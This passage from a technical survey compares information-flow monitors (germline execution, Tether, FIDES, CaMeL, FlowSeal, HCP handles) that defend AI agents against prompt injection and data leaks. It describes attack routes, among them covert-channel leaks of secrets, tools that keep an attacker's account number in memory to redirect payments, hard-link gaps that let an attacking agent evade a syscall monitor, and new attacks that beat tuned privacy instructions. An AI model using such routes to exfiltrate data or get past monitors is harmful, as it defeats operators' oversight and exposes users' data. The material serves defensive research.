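The formula resembles the boundary rule, but nobody has to declare a read set, because the broker supplies the state itself and can identify what the copy received. However, a tool that keeps its state only in process memory loses that state after every call, so its developer has to change the tool to use the slots.

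### The noninterference theorem

Aun and colleagues prove a property called *sink noninterference*. For any tool code, the sequence of requests that reaches a declared destination d is a function of five inputs:

requests(d) = F(m, X_d, S_d, t, P_d).

Here m is the public information about the call, X_d is the contents of the items d may see, and S_d is the state slot. The broker supplies t, the clock and random seed, and P_d is the set of replies the copy may receive. Items that d may not see are absent from the list, so changing their contents cannot change the requests.

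The proof traces the data available to the only copy that can reach d. That copy starts from a process without user data, and everything it receives afterwards is one of the five inputs, so its requests can depend on nothing else. The argument holds whatever the code computes, so encrypting or disguising a secret makes no difference. It also covers implicit flows inside the tool, since whether a request exists is part of the sequence.

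The theorem relies on five assumptions:

- Each copy can communicate only through the broker, and any process it starts ends with it. The timing of requests is excluded.
- The germline contains no user data.
- The operating system kernel, the broker, the signature checks and the deployer's labels are correct.
- The function's name, its arguments and the names of items are public. Secret content travels separately, as labeled items.
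- A reply from a service contains nothing more restricted than the service itself may receive.

The fourth assumption may require changes to existing tools, which often take text directly as an argument. Every copy receives the arguments, so a salary the agent puts in an argument is unprotected. A sixth assumption in the paper, about reproducible clocks and random numbers, affects only the evidence against a tool.

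### The smallest number of copies

The researchers also prove that no comparable mechanism could use fewer copies. A comparable mechanism learns about a tool only by running it, chooses the runs before any data can affect the choice, prevents disclosure by every possible tool, and leaves the behaviour of honest tools unchanged.

Such a mechanism needs at least one run for each distinct set of visible items. The proof compares two tools with the same declaration. One sends everything it holds to every destination, while the other sends each destination exactly what it may see. The mechanism must choose the same runs for both. If the run for a destination d contains an item d may not see, the first tool leaks it, and if the run lacks an item d may see, the second tool no longer works properly. The run must therefore contain exactly the items d may see. Destinations that may see the same items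 can still need separate runs if they may not receive the same replies.

Creating a copy only when the tool tries to contact a destination would save work, but it would also leak information, because the tool could reveal a secret bit by making contact only when the bit is 1. In a test with a 64-bit secret and one call per bit, the destination recovered all 64 bits. When the broker instead chose which copies to create based on the declared destinations, the destination received no information about the secret.

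### Results for germline execution

The main test ran 51 attack cases on five tool servers, three times each under every defence. The researchers planted unique strings in the protected data and checked whether any reached a destination not allowed to receive them. In the first four rows, each row adds a protection to the one above.

| Defence | Runs with a detected disclosure |
|---|---|
| Signature check | 114 of 153 (74.5%) |
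| Plus labels on tool results | 108 of 153 (70.6%) |
| Plus limits on files and destinations | 51 of 153 (33.3%) |
| Plus a new process for every call | 15 of 153 (9.8%) |
| Germline execution with one copy holding all inputs | 9 of 153 (5.9%) |
| Full germline execution | 0 of 153 |

Labels on results prevented only six disclosures, all in runs where the agent itself had forwarded protected data. They prevented none in the 108 runs where the tool was responsible. The fifth row is an *ablation*, a version with one component removed, and it shows that giving each recipient a separate copy prevented the last nine disclosures.

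The finding of zero detected disclosures covers only strings the detector could recognise, in cases the researchers wrote themselves. They also had a language model generate 91 working variants and detected no disclosures from those either. A list of approved destinations stopped the 71 variants that sent data to an attacker's server but none of the 20 that used an approved destination. The theorem supports the defence more strongly than these tests do, provided that its assumptions hold and the software implements it correctly.

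Reviewing the tools in advance was much less effective. After the researchers obfuscated the 52 releases with hidden code, a code scan flagged only one. A test that made three calls with decoy data flagged 28 but missed releases whose code waited for a later call or a particular document.

Calls that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, which was 2 to 28 times faster than starting a new process. A call with three copies took 97 milliseconds, almost as long as a call with a new process. In a session of 33 harmless calls, 31 needed only one copy. The researchers also ran four existing MCP servers without changing their code. All 780 calls returned the expected output, but the median times, measured on a different machine, rose from 1–18 milliseconds to 39–110 milliseconds.

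### Could the same method protect integrity?

The theorem's labels are sets of tags, which don't have to represent secrets. The payments company could therefore create an "untrusted" tag for text from emails and forbid data with that tag from reaching pay_invoice. The copy of format_account that prepares the number for the payment would receive neither the email nor any state derived from it. In call 3, it would have no stored answer from the email, so it would convert the account on file.

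This application follows from the theorem, but the paper doesn't test it. Like the boundary rule, it would miss an account number that a hostile developer had written into the tool's code. The assumption about replies is also weaker for integrity, because a remote server can invent an account number without receiving anything untrusted from the company, whereas it cannot reveal a secret it has never received.

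### Worst-case labels for remote tools

The broker can't copy a remote tool or clear its memory. Aun and colleagues therefore limit what a remote service receives and give every reply a *worst-case label*, which covers everything the service is permitted to receive. If a service is permitted to receive financial records, its reply carries the financial label even when the current call contains only public text.

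The test used a remote tool that returned protected data from an earlier call. When labels were based only on the current call, two of the planted strings reached a public destination, but none did with worst-case labels.

The drawback of worst-case labels appeared in a test with an honest remote tool that handled both public and restricted data. The agent tried to make three public posts based on the tool's replies. Labels based on the current call blocked one post and allowed two, while worst-case labels blocked all three. The test was too small for the rates to mean much, but it shows that worst-case labels can block harmless work even when the service has returned nothing secret.

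A deployer could track confidentiality more precisely by treating the entire service as one stored item that every call reads and writes. The item's label would rise only when the agent sent the service restricted data, not because the service had permission to receive such data. The deployer would still have to assume that the service had no other route to the company's secrets. For integrity, this method works only if nobody outside the company can influence the service. Otherwise the worst-case label for convert_currency is U, the same as the boundary rule gives an undescribed tool.

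### Analysing the code and restricting its effects

If the tool's developer cooperates, the monitor can get information about hidden effects from the code. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool whose description mentions only writing text to a file, but whose code also sends the length of the text to an outside server that collects usage statistics.

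Their analyser examines the code and produces a *synopsis*, a list of the effects that each input can influence. In the example, it shows that the text can influence both a file and a network message. The agent's software checks this list against the user's policy before every call.

The analyser covers every possible run, so it can't determine which file the tool will write to if the path arrives as an argument. The developer therefore wraps each file or network operation in a small sandbox that checks the actual path or destination. The agent's software sends the limits with the call, for example allowing writes only in the current project folder. The analyser checks that every effect goes through a sandbox and that no code can change the limits before they reach it.

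Adam and colleagues tested a prototype on three recorded scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. The prototype made the right decision in all six cases. The analyser without sandboxes made one mistake, blocking harmless work. A fixed sandbox around the whole server was right in three cases, no better than no protection. The policies were supplied as part of the test, so the results show that the method can enforce correct policies in these cases, but not how easily a deployer could write them.

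The analysis could reveal state that format_account keeps in a file. It would probably miss state held inside a running process, because the prototype lists file and network operations but not changes to the program's variables.

The method requires a lot of work from the developer, who has to run the analysis, add the sandboxes and prove that the server is running the analysed code. The proposed proof is remote attestation, which uses special hardware to identify a running program. The prototype handles servers written in Rust. According to the paper, false positives are likely to be more common in Python and JavaScript, which are common for tools but harder to analyse. The analyser also cannot examine shell commands, databases or web services.

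### Watching system calls with Tether

A monitor can observe some of a program's behaviour without reading its code by watching the program's *system calls*, which are requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program or contact a server. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that watches these calls when an agent runs a shell command. The monitor addresses a gap in ChainCaps, which missed some attacks that moved data through scripts and shell pipes.

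Tether handles each command in five steps:

1. It runs the command in a temporary layer over the file system, so that any changes stay separate from the real files.
2. It records the system calls and holds each outgoing network request.
3. It translates these events into simpler actions, such as reading a file, copying it or uploading it.
4. It checks the actions against the policy, using a label for each file and one for the agent's context.
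5. If the policy allows the actions, it saves the changes and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

Holding the requests also helps when a command reads and acts in one step, because Tether can check what the command has already read before any data leaves the machine.

Suppose format_account runs as a shell command and keeps its memory in a file. In call 1, the program writes data derived from the email to the file, and Tether labels the file untrusted. In call 3, the program reads that file, so its output makes the agent's context untrusted. The company doesn't need to know that the file exists, because Tether detects what the program reads and writes as it runs.

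### Why a recursive search reads everything

System calls show which files a program reads but not how it uses their contents. If a program reads file A and then writes file B, Tether assumes that data moved from A to B. This applies the boundary rule to a process instead of a tool.

A recursive search such as `grep -r` opens every file in a folder and its subfolders to look for a piece of text. Suppose only one file contains the text, that file is harmless, and the command prints one line from it. Tether detects that the same process also read every other file, and it can't determine which file the line came from, so it counts all of them as having entered the agent's context. If one file is secret, the policy blocks the command. With integrity labels, one untrusted file would make the whole context untrusted.

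The other files did influence the output, because a match in any of them would have added a line, but this influence is usually far smaller than the label implies. Sistla and colleagues call the problem a fundamental limitation of monitoring system calls.

### How many attacks Tether blocked

The researchers replayed recorded sessions from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest for system administration and LinuxArena for software engineering. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of the coding agent Claude Code that uses a language model to review commands. *Recall* is the share of attacks that a monitor blocks.

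| Monitor | Recall | Harmless sessions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, with Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Tether's false-positive rate was 2.3% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 5.0% on LinuxArena. Of its 74 false positives, 50 involved unrequested changes to protected files and 7 involved undeclared servers. The other 17 came from reading secret or sensitive files, sometimes through recursive searches.

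The recall figure covers only sessions in which Tether could observe and interpret every action. This selection favours Tether over Auto Mode, which can also judge what a command means. The paper estimates that 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest sessions and 22.1% of LinuxArena sessions require that kind of judgement. For example, an agent that adds malicious code to a file it is allowed to edit breaks no rule about where data may go.

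The main test also didn't cover background processes or databases. A stricter policy can block them altogether, but the paper doesn't report how much harmless work that would stop.

The false-positive rate may be higher in practice. The researchers refined the policy on benchmark sessions until it no longer blocked too much harmless work, so the test doesn't measure how well the policy would suit new tasks.

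Tether also depends on translating every relevant system call correctly. In a separate test, an attacking agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version. The rate fell to zero over three versions as the researchers fixed gaps, including one involving hard links, which give the same file a second name. The proofs about Tether's policy would not have revealed these gaps, because the proofs start from actions that have already been translated.

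The results are weaker evidence about untrusted data than about secrets and protected files. The benchmark policy labels any file or server without a specific rule as public and trusted, which is the opposite of how the boundary rule treats undescribed tools.

Memory on a remote server also remains a problem. Under Tether's published rules, uploading data to a server doesn't change the server's label. If format_account ran on a remote server labeled trusted, the attacker's account number could go out in call 1 and come back as trusted in call 3. To prevent this, the company would have to label the server untrusted, which would also taint every correct account number it returned.

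## What it costs never to lower taint

The boundary rule can raise a label but never lower it. Labels therefore build up as an agent works, and the monitor keeps treating the agent's data as untrusted long after the untrusted text is no longer relevant.

### Label creep

Researchers call this build-up of taint *label creep*, a term from older information-flow systems. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains why agents make the problem worse. Anything in the conversation could influence the model's next call, so a single untrusted result taints every call that follows.

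The monitor has already blocked one harmless payment this way, after the payments agent summarised an email. If the user types six payment instructions into that conversation, the monitor blocks all six.

If each tool result is untrusted with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that a conversation is still clean after n results is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1 and n = 20, this is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

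| Chance that a result is untrusted | Clean after 5 results | After 20 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 17% | 0.08% | less than 0.01% |

These figures are only illustrative. Real results aren't independent, because an agent that manages a mailbox reads a stranger's text on its first call, while one that queries only a company database may never do so. But the figures show that a long conversation will probably end up tainted even if nine out of ten results are trustworthy.

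The model can also add taint that the task doesn't require. In one Slack task, Costa and colleagues found that the model requested a list of channels, which is untrusted data, even though the user had already named the channel.

Starting a new conversation clears the context label, and in the ChainCaps tests a similar reset cut wrongly blocked scenarios from 45% to 20%. But a new conversation doesn't clear the labels on stored data. If the agent saves a note while its context is untrusted, the note gets the label U, and reading it the next day taints the new conversation. Under the safer version of step 5 in the boundary rule, which joins an item's old label with the new one, the note keeps the label U permanently, even after the user replaces its text. Kim and colleagues rank agents by how freely they accept outside data and how long their memory lasts, and label creep will most affect agents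 at the flexible end of both scales.

### Values, calls and tasks

Three quantities are easy to confuse: values whose labels are too high, calls that the monitor wrongly blocks, and tasks that fail.

An over-tainted value does no harm until it reaches a sink. If the user only wants summaries, the agent can work in an untrusted context without having any calls blocked. The harm also depends on the sink's policy. In the travel tasks of AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues let many tools run in an untrusted context as long as they revealed nothing confidential. With GPT-4o, an ordinary agent completed 70% of these tasks without policy checks and 73% with them. The difference is within the variation between runs, so the labels did not measurably reduce task completion in these tasks.

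The agent may still find another way to finish the task after the monitor wrongly blocks a call. A task can also fail when no call was wrongly blocked, either because the model made a mistake or because the monitor correctly blocked a call that a stranger's text had determined.

Error rates for calls and tasks can therefore differ widely. Suppose the monitor blocks 20% of harmless sink calls and every task makes five of them. If the errors are independent, only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of tasks run without interruption. If label creep causes the errors, they may cluster instead, with every call blocked in one task out of five and none in the rest. Then 80% of tasks run without interruption, although the rate per call is the same. Tether's 4.7% false-positive rate is per session, so it isn't comparable with a rate per call.

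### What policy checks cost on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues measured how many tasks an agent completed with each of two planners. A planner is the part of an agent that decides what to do with each new message. The basic planner gives the whole conversation one context label. FIDES keeps untrusted results out of the model's conversation, so they raise the context label only if the model asks to read them. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without attacks, averaged over five runs, with GPT-4o first and OpenAI's o1 second. The means weight each suite equally.

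| Suite | Basic planner, no checks | Basic planner, checks | FIDES, no checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 / 70.0 | 37.0 / 48.0 | 63.5 / 77.5 | 59.0 / 64.5 |
| Travel | 70.0 / 82.0 | 73.0 / 75.0 | 50.0 / 75.0 | 41.0 / 68.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 / 96.2 | 37.5 / 37.5 | 65.0 / 78.8 | 52.5 / 56.2 |
| Slack | 93.3 / 87.6 | 20.0 / 17.1 | 63.8 / 79.0 | 47.6 / 54.3 |
| Mean | 84.3 / 84.0 | 41.9 / 44.4 | 60.6 / 77.6 | 50.0 / 60.8 |

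The paper states that, with checks on, FIDES completes 8% more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1. The means show that these are percentage points, equivalent to relative gains of 19% and 37%. The suites differ in size, and weighting them by number of tasks gives gains of about 11 and 16 points.

The columns without checks let us separate the loss caused by the planner from the loss caused by the checks. For the basic planner, the checks alone lowered the score by 42 points with GPT-4o and 40 with o1. For FIDES with GPT-4o, changing the planner lowered the score by 24 points, and the checks lowered it by another 11. With o1, the new planner lowered it by 6 points and the checks by another 17. The stronger model handled the hidden results better, which left more tasks for the checks to block.

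The paper's opening gives only the 6-point loss from the new planner and omits that this figure is for o1. A deployer with a weaker model could lose much more before the monitor blocked anything.

The checks that caused these losses also stopped every attack on both planners. Without them, the basic planner with GPT-4o allowed 152 successful injections and FIDES allowed 21, by the authors' own count after they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. Most of the protection in FIDES therefore came from the new planner, and the checks stopped the last 21 attacks with a loss of 11 points.

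The monitor was right to block many of the failed tasks. Costa and colleagues call a task *data dependent* if the right calls depend on what the tools return, as when a user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. These make up 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks. In many of them, untrusted text chooses the action, which the policy forbids.

That leaves at most 56% of banking tasks and 57% of Slack tasks for FIDES to complete as intended. With o1, it completed 56% and 54%, which suggests that more accurate labels would help little in these two suites. The evidence is imperfect because an agent can complete a data-dependent task by luck. In one banking task, the GPT-4o agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged a transaction by its size, without reading the untrusted description, and correctly changed the password.

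Zhong and colleagues reached a similar limit with a system that tries to ignore irrelevant taint. It completed at most a third of the Slack tasks, many of which require the agent to read an untrusted website and act on its contents. They consider such tasks unsafe unless the user confirms the action.

The losses would have been larger under the payments company's strict policy, because these runs used the looser one, which ignores argument labels.

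### CaMeL with and without its policies

CaMeL changes the planner more radically. One model writes a complete program from the user's request before any tool returns data. A second model, which can't call tools, reads the untrusted text.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With policy checks, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs (37.5%) with each of two models, about half as many as without them. They also cite a test on the Slack suite, in which CaMeL completed 7 of 21 tasks with its policies. In the same test, TypeGuard, which checks the agent's programs with Haskell's type system, completed 15 tasks, but only 8 after its developers enabled comparable policies.

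The policy checks had few attacks left to stop. Garby and colleagues divided the 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack into two groups. In 97 combinations, the attack needs a tool call or file that the program for the user's task would not normally include, so writing the program in advance usually defeats it. In the other 47, the attack could succeed through calls already in the program. Even without policy checks, CaMeL with one of the models resisted the attack in 138 of 141 runs in this harder group.

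Advance planning failed in two runs of the easier group. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly, and the model wrote a program that could run any tool the file named. With policy checks, CaMeL blocked every attack in both groups.

Garby and colleagues also tested their own agent, Randori, which can lower labels. Randori always enforces its labels, but the model can lower one by writing an endorsement into the program before it reads any untrusted data. Randori completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with its policies. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs, both on the same task, in which the user told the agent to pay whatever a file specified and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

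When the researchers removed endorsement, this attack failed, but so did legitimate requests to read a file and act on it. Three of the 16 tasks became impossible. This measures the loss from never lowering taint more directly than the comparison with CaMeL does, because the planner and the labels stay the same. It also shows the risk of endorsement, since the model decides what to endorse and nothing in the basic design stops it from endorsing too much.

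### The planner's share of the loss with newer models

GPT-4o and o1 date from 2024, so newer models might handle these restrictions better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) tests this for CaMeL's planner under a policy that permits every call, so none of the measured loss comes from labels blocking calls.

The evaluation used AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which one agent assigns parts of a professional task to four specialists. It covered 112 tasks, after excluding 29 that no agent could complete as written. Running every agent under CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 points on average across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average loss was 13.4 points.

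Much of the difficulty is that the model must write code to process a tool's result before seeing one. An ordinary agent can look at the result and work out its structure. CaMeL performed reasonably well only after the researchers added the exact format of every result to the tool descriptions.

They also tested an extension that stops tool results from entering the instructions one agent gives another. It lowered performance by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models. Better models therefore reduce the loss caused by the planner but don't eliminate it. Comparing an unprotected agent with CaMeL and its policies would overstate the loss caused by taint, because the difference also includes the planner's loss.

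### A monitor that never releases anything

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when nothing can remove a confidentiality label. The paper's system, FlowSeal, protects the private records an agent holds about a person. Once the agent has read a record, the agent's context carries a restrictive label, and FlowSeal intercepts every message to an outside recipient.

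A separate language model then compares the message with the private records and decides whether to release it. The researchers replaced this model with either a rule that releases every message or one that blocks every message. They also tested FlowSeal without any interception. They measured leak rates using an attack that disguises a request for private data as work on a shared document.

| Version of FlowSeal | Harmless tasks completed | Private items leaked under attack |
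|---|---|---|
| No interception | 81.2% | 28.4% |
| Release everything | 79.4% | 24.9% |
| Let the checker decide | 72.4% | 0.5% |
| Block everything | 0% | 1.3% |

The harmless tasks contained no requests for private information. In one, a woman asks for general advice on supporting her former husband's mental wellness, and the agent can answer without revealing his diagnosis. A monitor produces a false positive if it blocks that answer because the agent has read the diagnosis.

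The 0% result comes from an extreme case. FlowSeal recognized none of the recipients, and the data owners ignored all requests for permission, so the agent had no legitimate way to send anything. A deployment with a list of trusted recipients would lose less. The test used only one agent model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It also concerned secrets, so it doesn't predict how often untrusted data would block a payment.

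Still, blocking everything made the agent useless for these tasks and did not reduce leaks below the rate with the checker. But FlowSeal's proof of confidentiality holds only if the checker, which is a language model, makes no mistakes.

### Asking a person to approve

A monitor can send a suspicious call to a person instead of blocking it. This saves tasks that would otherwise fail, but it takes up the person's time, and most of that time may go on harmless calls.

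Suppose an agent makes 10,000 sink calls, of which 10 are attacks. The monitor flags all 10 attacks and 20% of the 9,990 harmless calls. The reviewer receives 1,998 false alarms and 10 real ones, so about one alarm in 200 is real. Reviewing them all at ten seconds each takes more than five and a half hours.

Reducing the false-positive rate to 1% would leave about 100 false alarms, and 9% of all alarms would be real. The rate would have to fall to 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real. Even a fairly accurate monitor will mostly interrupt people for nothing, mainly because attacks are rare.

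The defence also depends on the reviewer's judgement. If a tired reviewer rejects only half of the real attacks, five of the 10 succeed, even though the monitor flagged all of them.

Zhong and colleagues estimated how often a monitor would ask unnecessarily. They wrote 37 tasks involving shopping, payments and flights, and judged by hand which tool calls needed the user's permission to reveal private data. Asking whenever the conversation contained private data produced unnecessary requests in 30% of tasks. Two versions of their own system, which estimate what data a call really depends on, reduced this to 8% and 16%. Each version also failed to ask in 11% of tasks where it should have. (The paper swaps the definitions of false positives and false negatives, but its discussion of the results uses the usual meanings.)

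The 30% probably understates the burden on harmless work, because it is a share of all 37 tasks, and about half of those involved a disclosure that needed permission.

When the agent asked before every call, it completed 91% of tasks if the user always agreed and none if the user always refused. The two versions of Zhong and colleagues' system completed 40% and 43% of tasks even if the user refused every request.

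An agent may withhold records it could have shared because it doesn't ask for permission. Shim and colleagues gave agents legitimate requests for private records and told a simulated owner to consent whenever asked. With FlowSeal, the agent disclosed only 33% of the records, compared with 61% to 86% under four other defences. It asked for consent an average of 0.71 times per run, compared with 0.92 to 1.01 under the other defences. Shim and colleagues attribute the lower disclosure to the agent asking less often.

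None of these experiments measured how real people respond to repeated approval requests. Zhong and colleagues argue that constant prompts make users approve without thinking or abandon the system, and Costa and colleagues also warn of confirmation fatigue. Both claims are plausible, but neither paper tests them. Zhong and colleagues considered only users who always agree or always refuse, and Shim and colleagues simulated their users. A proper test would vary how many harmless requests people see before an attack and measure how many people reject the attack.

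### Is the guarantee worth the loss?

The case for accepting the loss is that attackers adapt. A defence that relies on a model's judgement may stop every attack in a benchmark and still fail against a new attack. A rule based on labels doesn't depend on how the attacker words the message.

Shim and colleagues provide good evidence of this problem. They tested a set of privacy instructions that earlier researchers had refined through repeated simulated attacks. An agent with these instructions leaked 1.9% to 3.0% of private items under attacks from that earlier work. It leaked 44% to 76% under three new kinds of attack, so the earlier figures did not predict what a new attacker could achieve.

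Current models already resist most benchmark attacks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, GPT-5.5 without any added defence resisted all 949 attacks on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, while Claude Fable 5 failed in 1.5% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 36%. Judged by these results alone, accepting a 13-point loss gives the newest models very little extra protection. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and the researchers note that adaptive attackers in large-scale tests have succeeded against every frontier model evaluated.

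The guarantee also depends on correct labels. In one of Zhong and colleagues' tests, a possible injection appeared in text that they had labeled trusted, so their system didn't track it. Undeclared memory inside a tool can cause the same failure.

Whether the loss is worthwhile then depends on the damage a successful attack would do. Let p be the chance per task that an attack succeeds without the checks, L the loss it causes, c the share of tasks that fail because of the checks, and V the value of a completed task. If the checks stop every attack, they pay for themselves when

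p × L > c × V.

With o1, the checks in FIDES reduce task completion by 17 points. If a task is worth 5 dollars and a fraudulent payment would be 10,000 dollars, the checks are worthwhile when more than about one task in 12,000 would otherwise lead to a successful attack. The same loss of tasks would be much harder to justify for an agent that can at worst post an embarrassing message. Benchmarks can help estimate c, but not p, because they don't show how often anyone will attack a particular company.

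The opposing view is that operators will switch off a monitor that blocks too much, leaving them with no protection. None of the studies discussed here followed operators after deployment, so the evidence for this is indirect. Designers do relax their own rules to keep agents useful, as Tether's designers did with their benchmark policy.

This suggests that a monitor may gradually become less strict through exceptions, even if nobody turns it off. Garby and colleagues point out that such exceptions are hard to audit, because a reviewer looking at a particular run can't tell whether a restricted value was let through deliberately or leaked.

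Under both views, the performance loss could vary with the work. With the basic planner, the checks lower performance by at most 7 points on travel tasks but by more than 70 on Slack tasks. A company whose users type every payment instruction, and start a new conversation for each one, might hardly notice the monitor. If its invoices arrive by email, the strict policy blocks every payment whose amount comes from an invoice, and more accurate labels wouldn't help. The company needs a way to accept an untrusted value that it has good reason to pay.

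## Ways to reduce false positives without opening the tool

A deployer can reduce false positives without learning anything about a tool's code. Some methods keep untrusted text away from calls that don't need it, so the labels of those calls never rise. Others deliberately lower a label, which a company that pays emailed invoices needs to do.

### Labels for separate fields

A monitor can label each field of a result separately. In FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, any part of a structured result can carry a label, which also applies to everything nested inside that part. An email can then have a trusted sender field and an untrusted body.

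Labeling each field separately is sound if each label covers everything that influenced its field. For an opaque tool, information about those influences has to come from the tool's server or from a wrapper that the deployer writes. convert_currency has neither, so all its fields stay U. The label on a list also has to cover what influenced its length. If a list of emails is labeled T and only the emails in it are labeled U, the model can still count them, and any stranger can change the count by sending another.

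Field labels reduce false positives only if the untrusted fields stay out of the conversation. If the whole result enters it, the context label joins all the field labels.

### Hiding untrusted results in variables

FIDES keeps them out with a planner that stores untrusted values in memory and gives the model only their names. Algorithm 6 works as follows:

1. When a tool returns, the planner compares the result's label with the context label.
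2. If the result's label is higher, the planner stores the value and its label under a new variable name. Only the name enters the conversation.
3. Otherwise, the planner repeats the check for each field or list item, and adds whatever passes to the conversation.
4. It queries the model with the conversation, whose label has not changed.
5. If the model uses a variable name as an argument, the planner replaces it with the stored value and label before the policy check.

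The model can also call `query_llm`, which asks an isolated model with no tools a question about a variable and stores the answer in another variable. The `inspect` tool reveals a variable's contents and raises the context label.

With a context label alone, the monitor blocked the payment when the user typed, "Summarise Halden's latest email, then pay Halden Paper 1,080 euros." With variables, the same task goes through under the strict policy:

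| Call | Request | Arguments | Added to the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_email(message 7) | T | T | the sender, and variable names for the subject and text |
| query_llm("Summarise", variable with the text) | T | T, U | a variable name for the summary |
| directory_lookup(Halden Paper) | T | T | the account on file |
| pay_invoice(account on file, 1,080) | T | T, T | the payment reference |
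| inspect(variable with the summary) | T | U | the summary, which raises the context label to U |

The agent opens the summary last, when it has no sensitive calls left to make. If it had opened the summary before paying, the monitor would have blocked the payment.

The method is sound because the model chooses its calls from a conversation that contains no untrusted text. A malicious email can still cause the isolated model to write an empty or false summary, but that summary has the label U. Soundness depends on the field labels being correct and the variable names revealing nothing about the contents.

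Storing an emailed amount in a variable doesn't make it trusted, so the strict policy still blocks a request to pay the amount on Halden's invoice. But FIDES lets a deployer write a separate rule for each argument, so the company could require a trusted account and accept an untrusted amount. Halden could then overcharge the company, but a stranger couldn't redirect the payment.

A planner can't complete many tasks if all data is hidden from it. A version of the planner that could never open or query a variable stopped every attack in AgentDojo, even without policy checks, but with GPT-4o it completed only 38% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the suite.

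### Passing handles between tools

A *handle* is an identifier that the runtime, the software that runs the tools, gives the agent in place of a tool's output. The runtime keeps the output, and the agent can pass the handle to another tool. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) tests handles in HCP, a runtime for tools that use MCP or similar protocols. Before HCP delivers the data behind a handle, it checks that the caller owns the handle, that the handle hasn't expired, and that the destination may receive this type of data. With *sealed reads*, a tool that reads classified data returns only a handle, so the agent never receives the text.

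Liu ran scripted sequences of calls on real MCP servers and compared handles with a budget like the one in ChainCaps, which restricts the whole session after a sensitive read. The table shows some of the results.

| Sequence of calls | Permissions only | Session budget | Handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a secret, then send an unrelated note | completed | refused | completed |
| Copy a secret to a permitted private file | completed | refused | completed |
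| Send a secret to a forbidden address | leaked | blocked | blocked |
| Send a secret that the caller already knows | leaked | blocked | leaked |
| Copy a secret with the wrong label to a forbidden file | leaked | leaked | leaked |

Across the whole test, the session budget blocked four of six harmless sequences, while handles blocked none. A separate test showed that sealed reads also cause a false positive, because they stop the agent from showing classified text even to a user who is allowed to see it.

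Handles keep labels sound only if the agent has no other copy of the data. The same limit applies to integrity, because a model that has already read an attacker's account number can pass it to pay_invoice without using a handle. HCP checks labels only when data moves through a handle, so a monitor would still need the boundary rule for whatever the receiving tool returns.

Liu designed HCP and also wrote the gateway it was mainly compared with. The two gave the same outcome in every sequence, which suggests that the benefit comes from the handles rather than HCP's particular design. The scripts don't show how reliably a model would use handles. Handles in HCP added only 0.2 to 0.3 milliseconds to a file copy that took 2.3 milliseconds, but HCP's memory use grew by 10.1 megabytes over 1,000 copies, compared with 1.3 megabytes for the gateway with handles.

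### Fresh contexts and branches

Starting a new conversation for each task is sound only if nothing untrusted enters it unlabeled, which rules out several convenient shortcuts:

- a summary that the model wrote after it had read untrusted text
- notes from earlier tasks whose labels the application didn't save
- an opening instruction that a tainted model wrote for itself
- text that a tool remembers from an earlier call, unless the deployer uses something like the disposable copies of Aun and colleagues

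The user may repeat an amount from an old email, but then the user has vouched for it.

*APPA* offers a way to isolate part of a task without losing the conversation. The agent creates a *branch*, which starts with a copy of the conversation and its current label. The branch reads the email, and only the branch's label rises. If the agent discards the branch, the main conversation keeps its old label. If the branch returns a value v, the new label is

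ℓ′_main = ℓ_main ⊔ ℓ(v).

The branch has to inherit the old label. Otherwise, an agent that had already read an attacker's email could remove the taint from that text by opening a branch that started at T.

The proof covers labels and the text of the conversation. Discarding a branch doesn't undo emails or payments that the branch has already sent. A discarded branch can also reveal a little information, because the main agent can see that the branch failed, and an attacker's text may have caused the failure.

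### Regenerating an answer without its untrusted inputs

Sometimes untrusted text is already in the conversation but the next call doesn't need it. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping only the labels of inputs that influenced the model's answer. According to Costa and colleagues, the method finds those inputs and regenerates the answer from them alone.

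The second generation justifies the lower label. Let t be the trusted messages, u the untrusted ones, and M the model. The original answer is M(t, u). Labeling it T means claiming that M(t, u) would be the same for every possible u, including untested emails, but an influence estimate such as NeuroTaint's is based only on the u that arrived and perhaps one replacement.

The regenerated answer, M(t), is computed without u, so no email can change it, whatever happens inside the model. If the estimate was wrong and the email did matter, the model lacks information it needs. The agent may then fail or make a guess that the attacker didn't supply.

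The decision whether to use M(t) usually depends on u. If the alternatives are M(t) with the label T and M(t, u) with the label U, an attacker can at worst control whether a call that the trusted messages already support goes ahead. The danger is greater if the method can also drop trusted messages. Suppose the user orders a payment and later types, "Hold that payment." If an email causes the method to drop the second message as irrelevant, the model may regenerate the payment from trusted text alone. A safe method therefore keeps every message whose label is low enough, even if it seems irrelevant.

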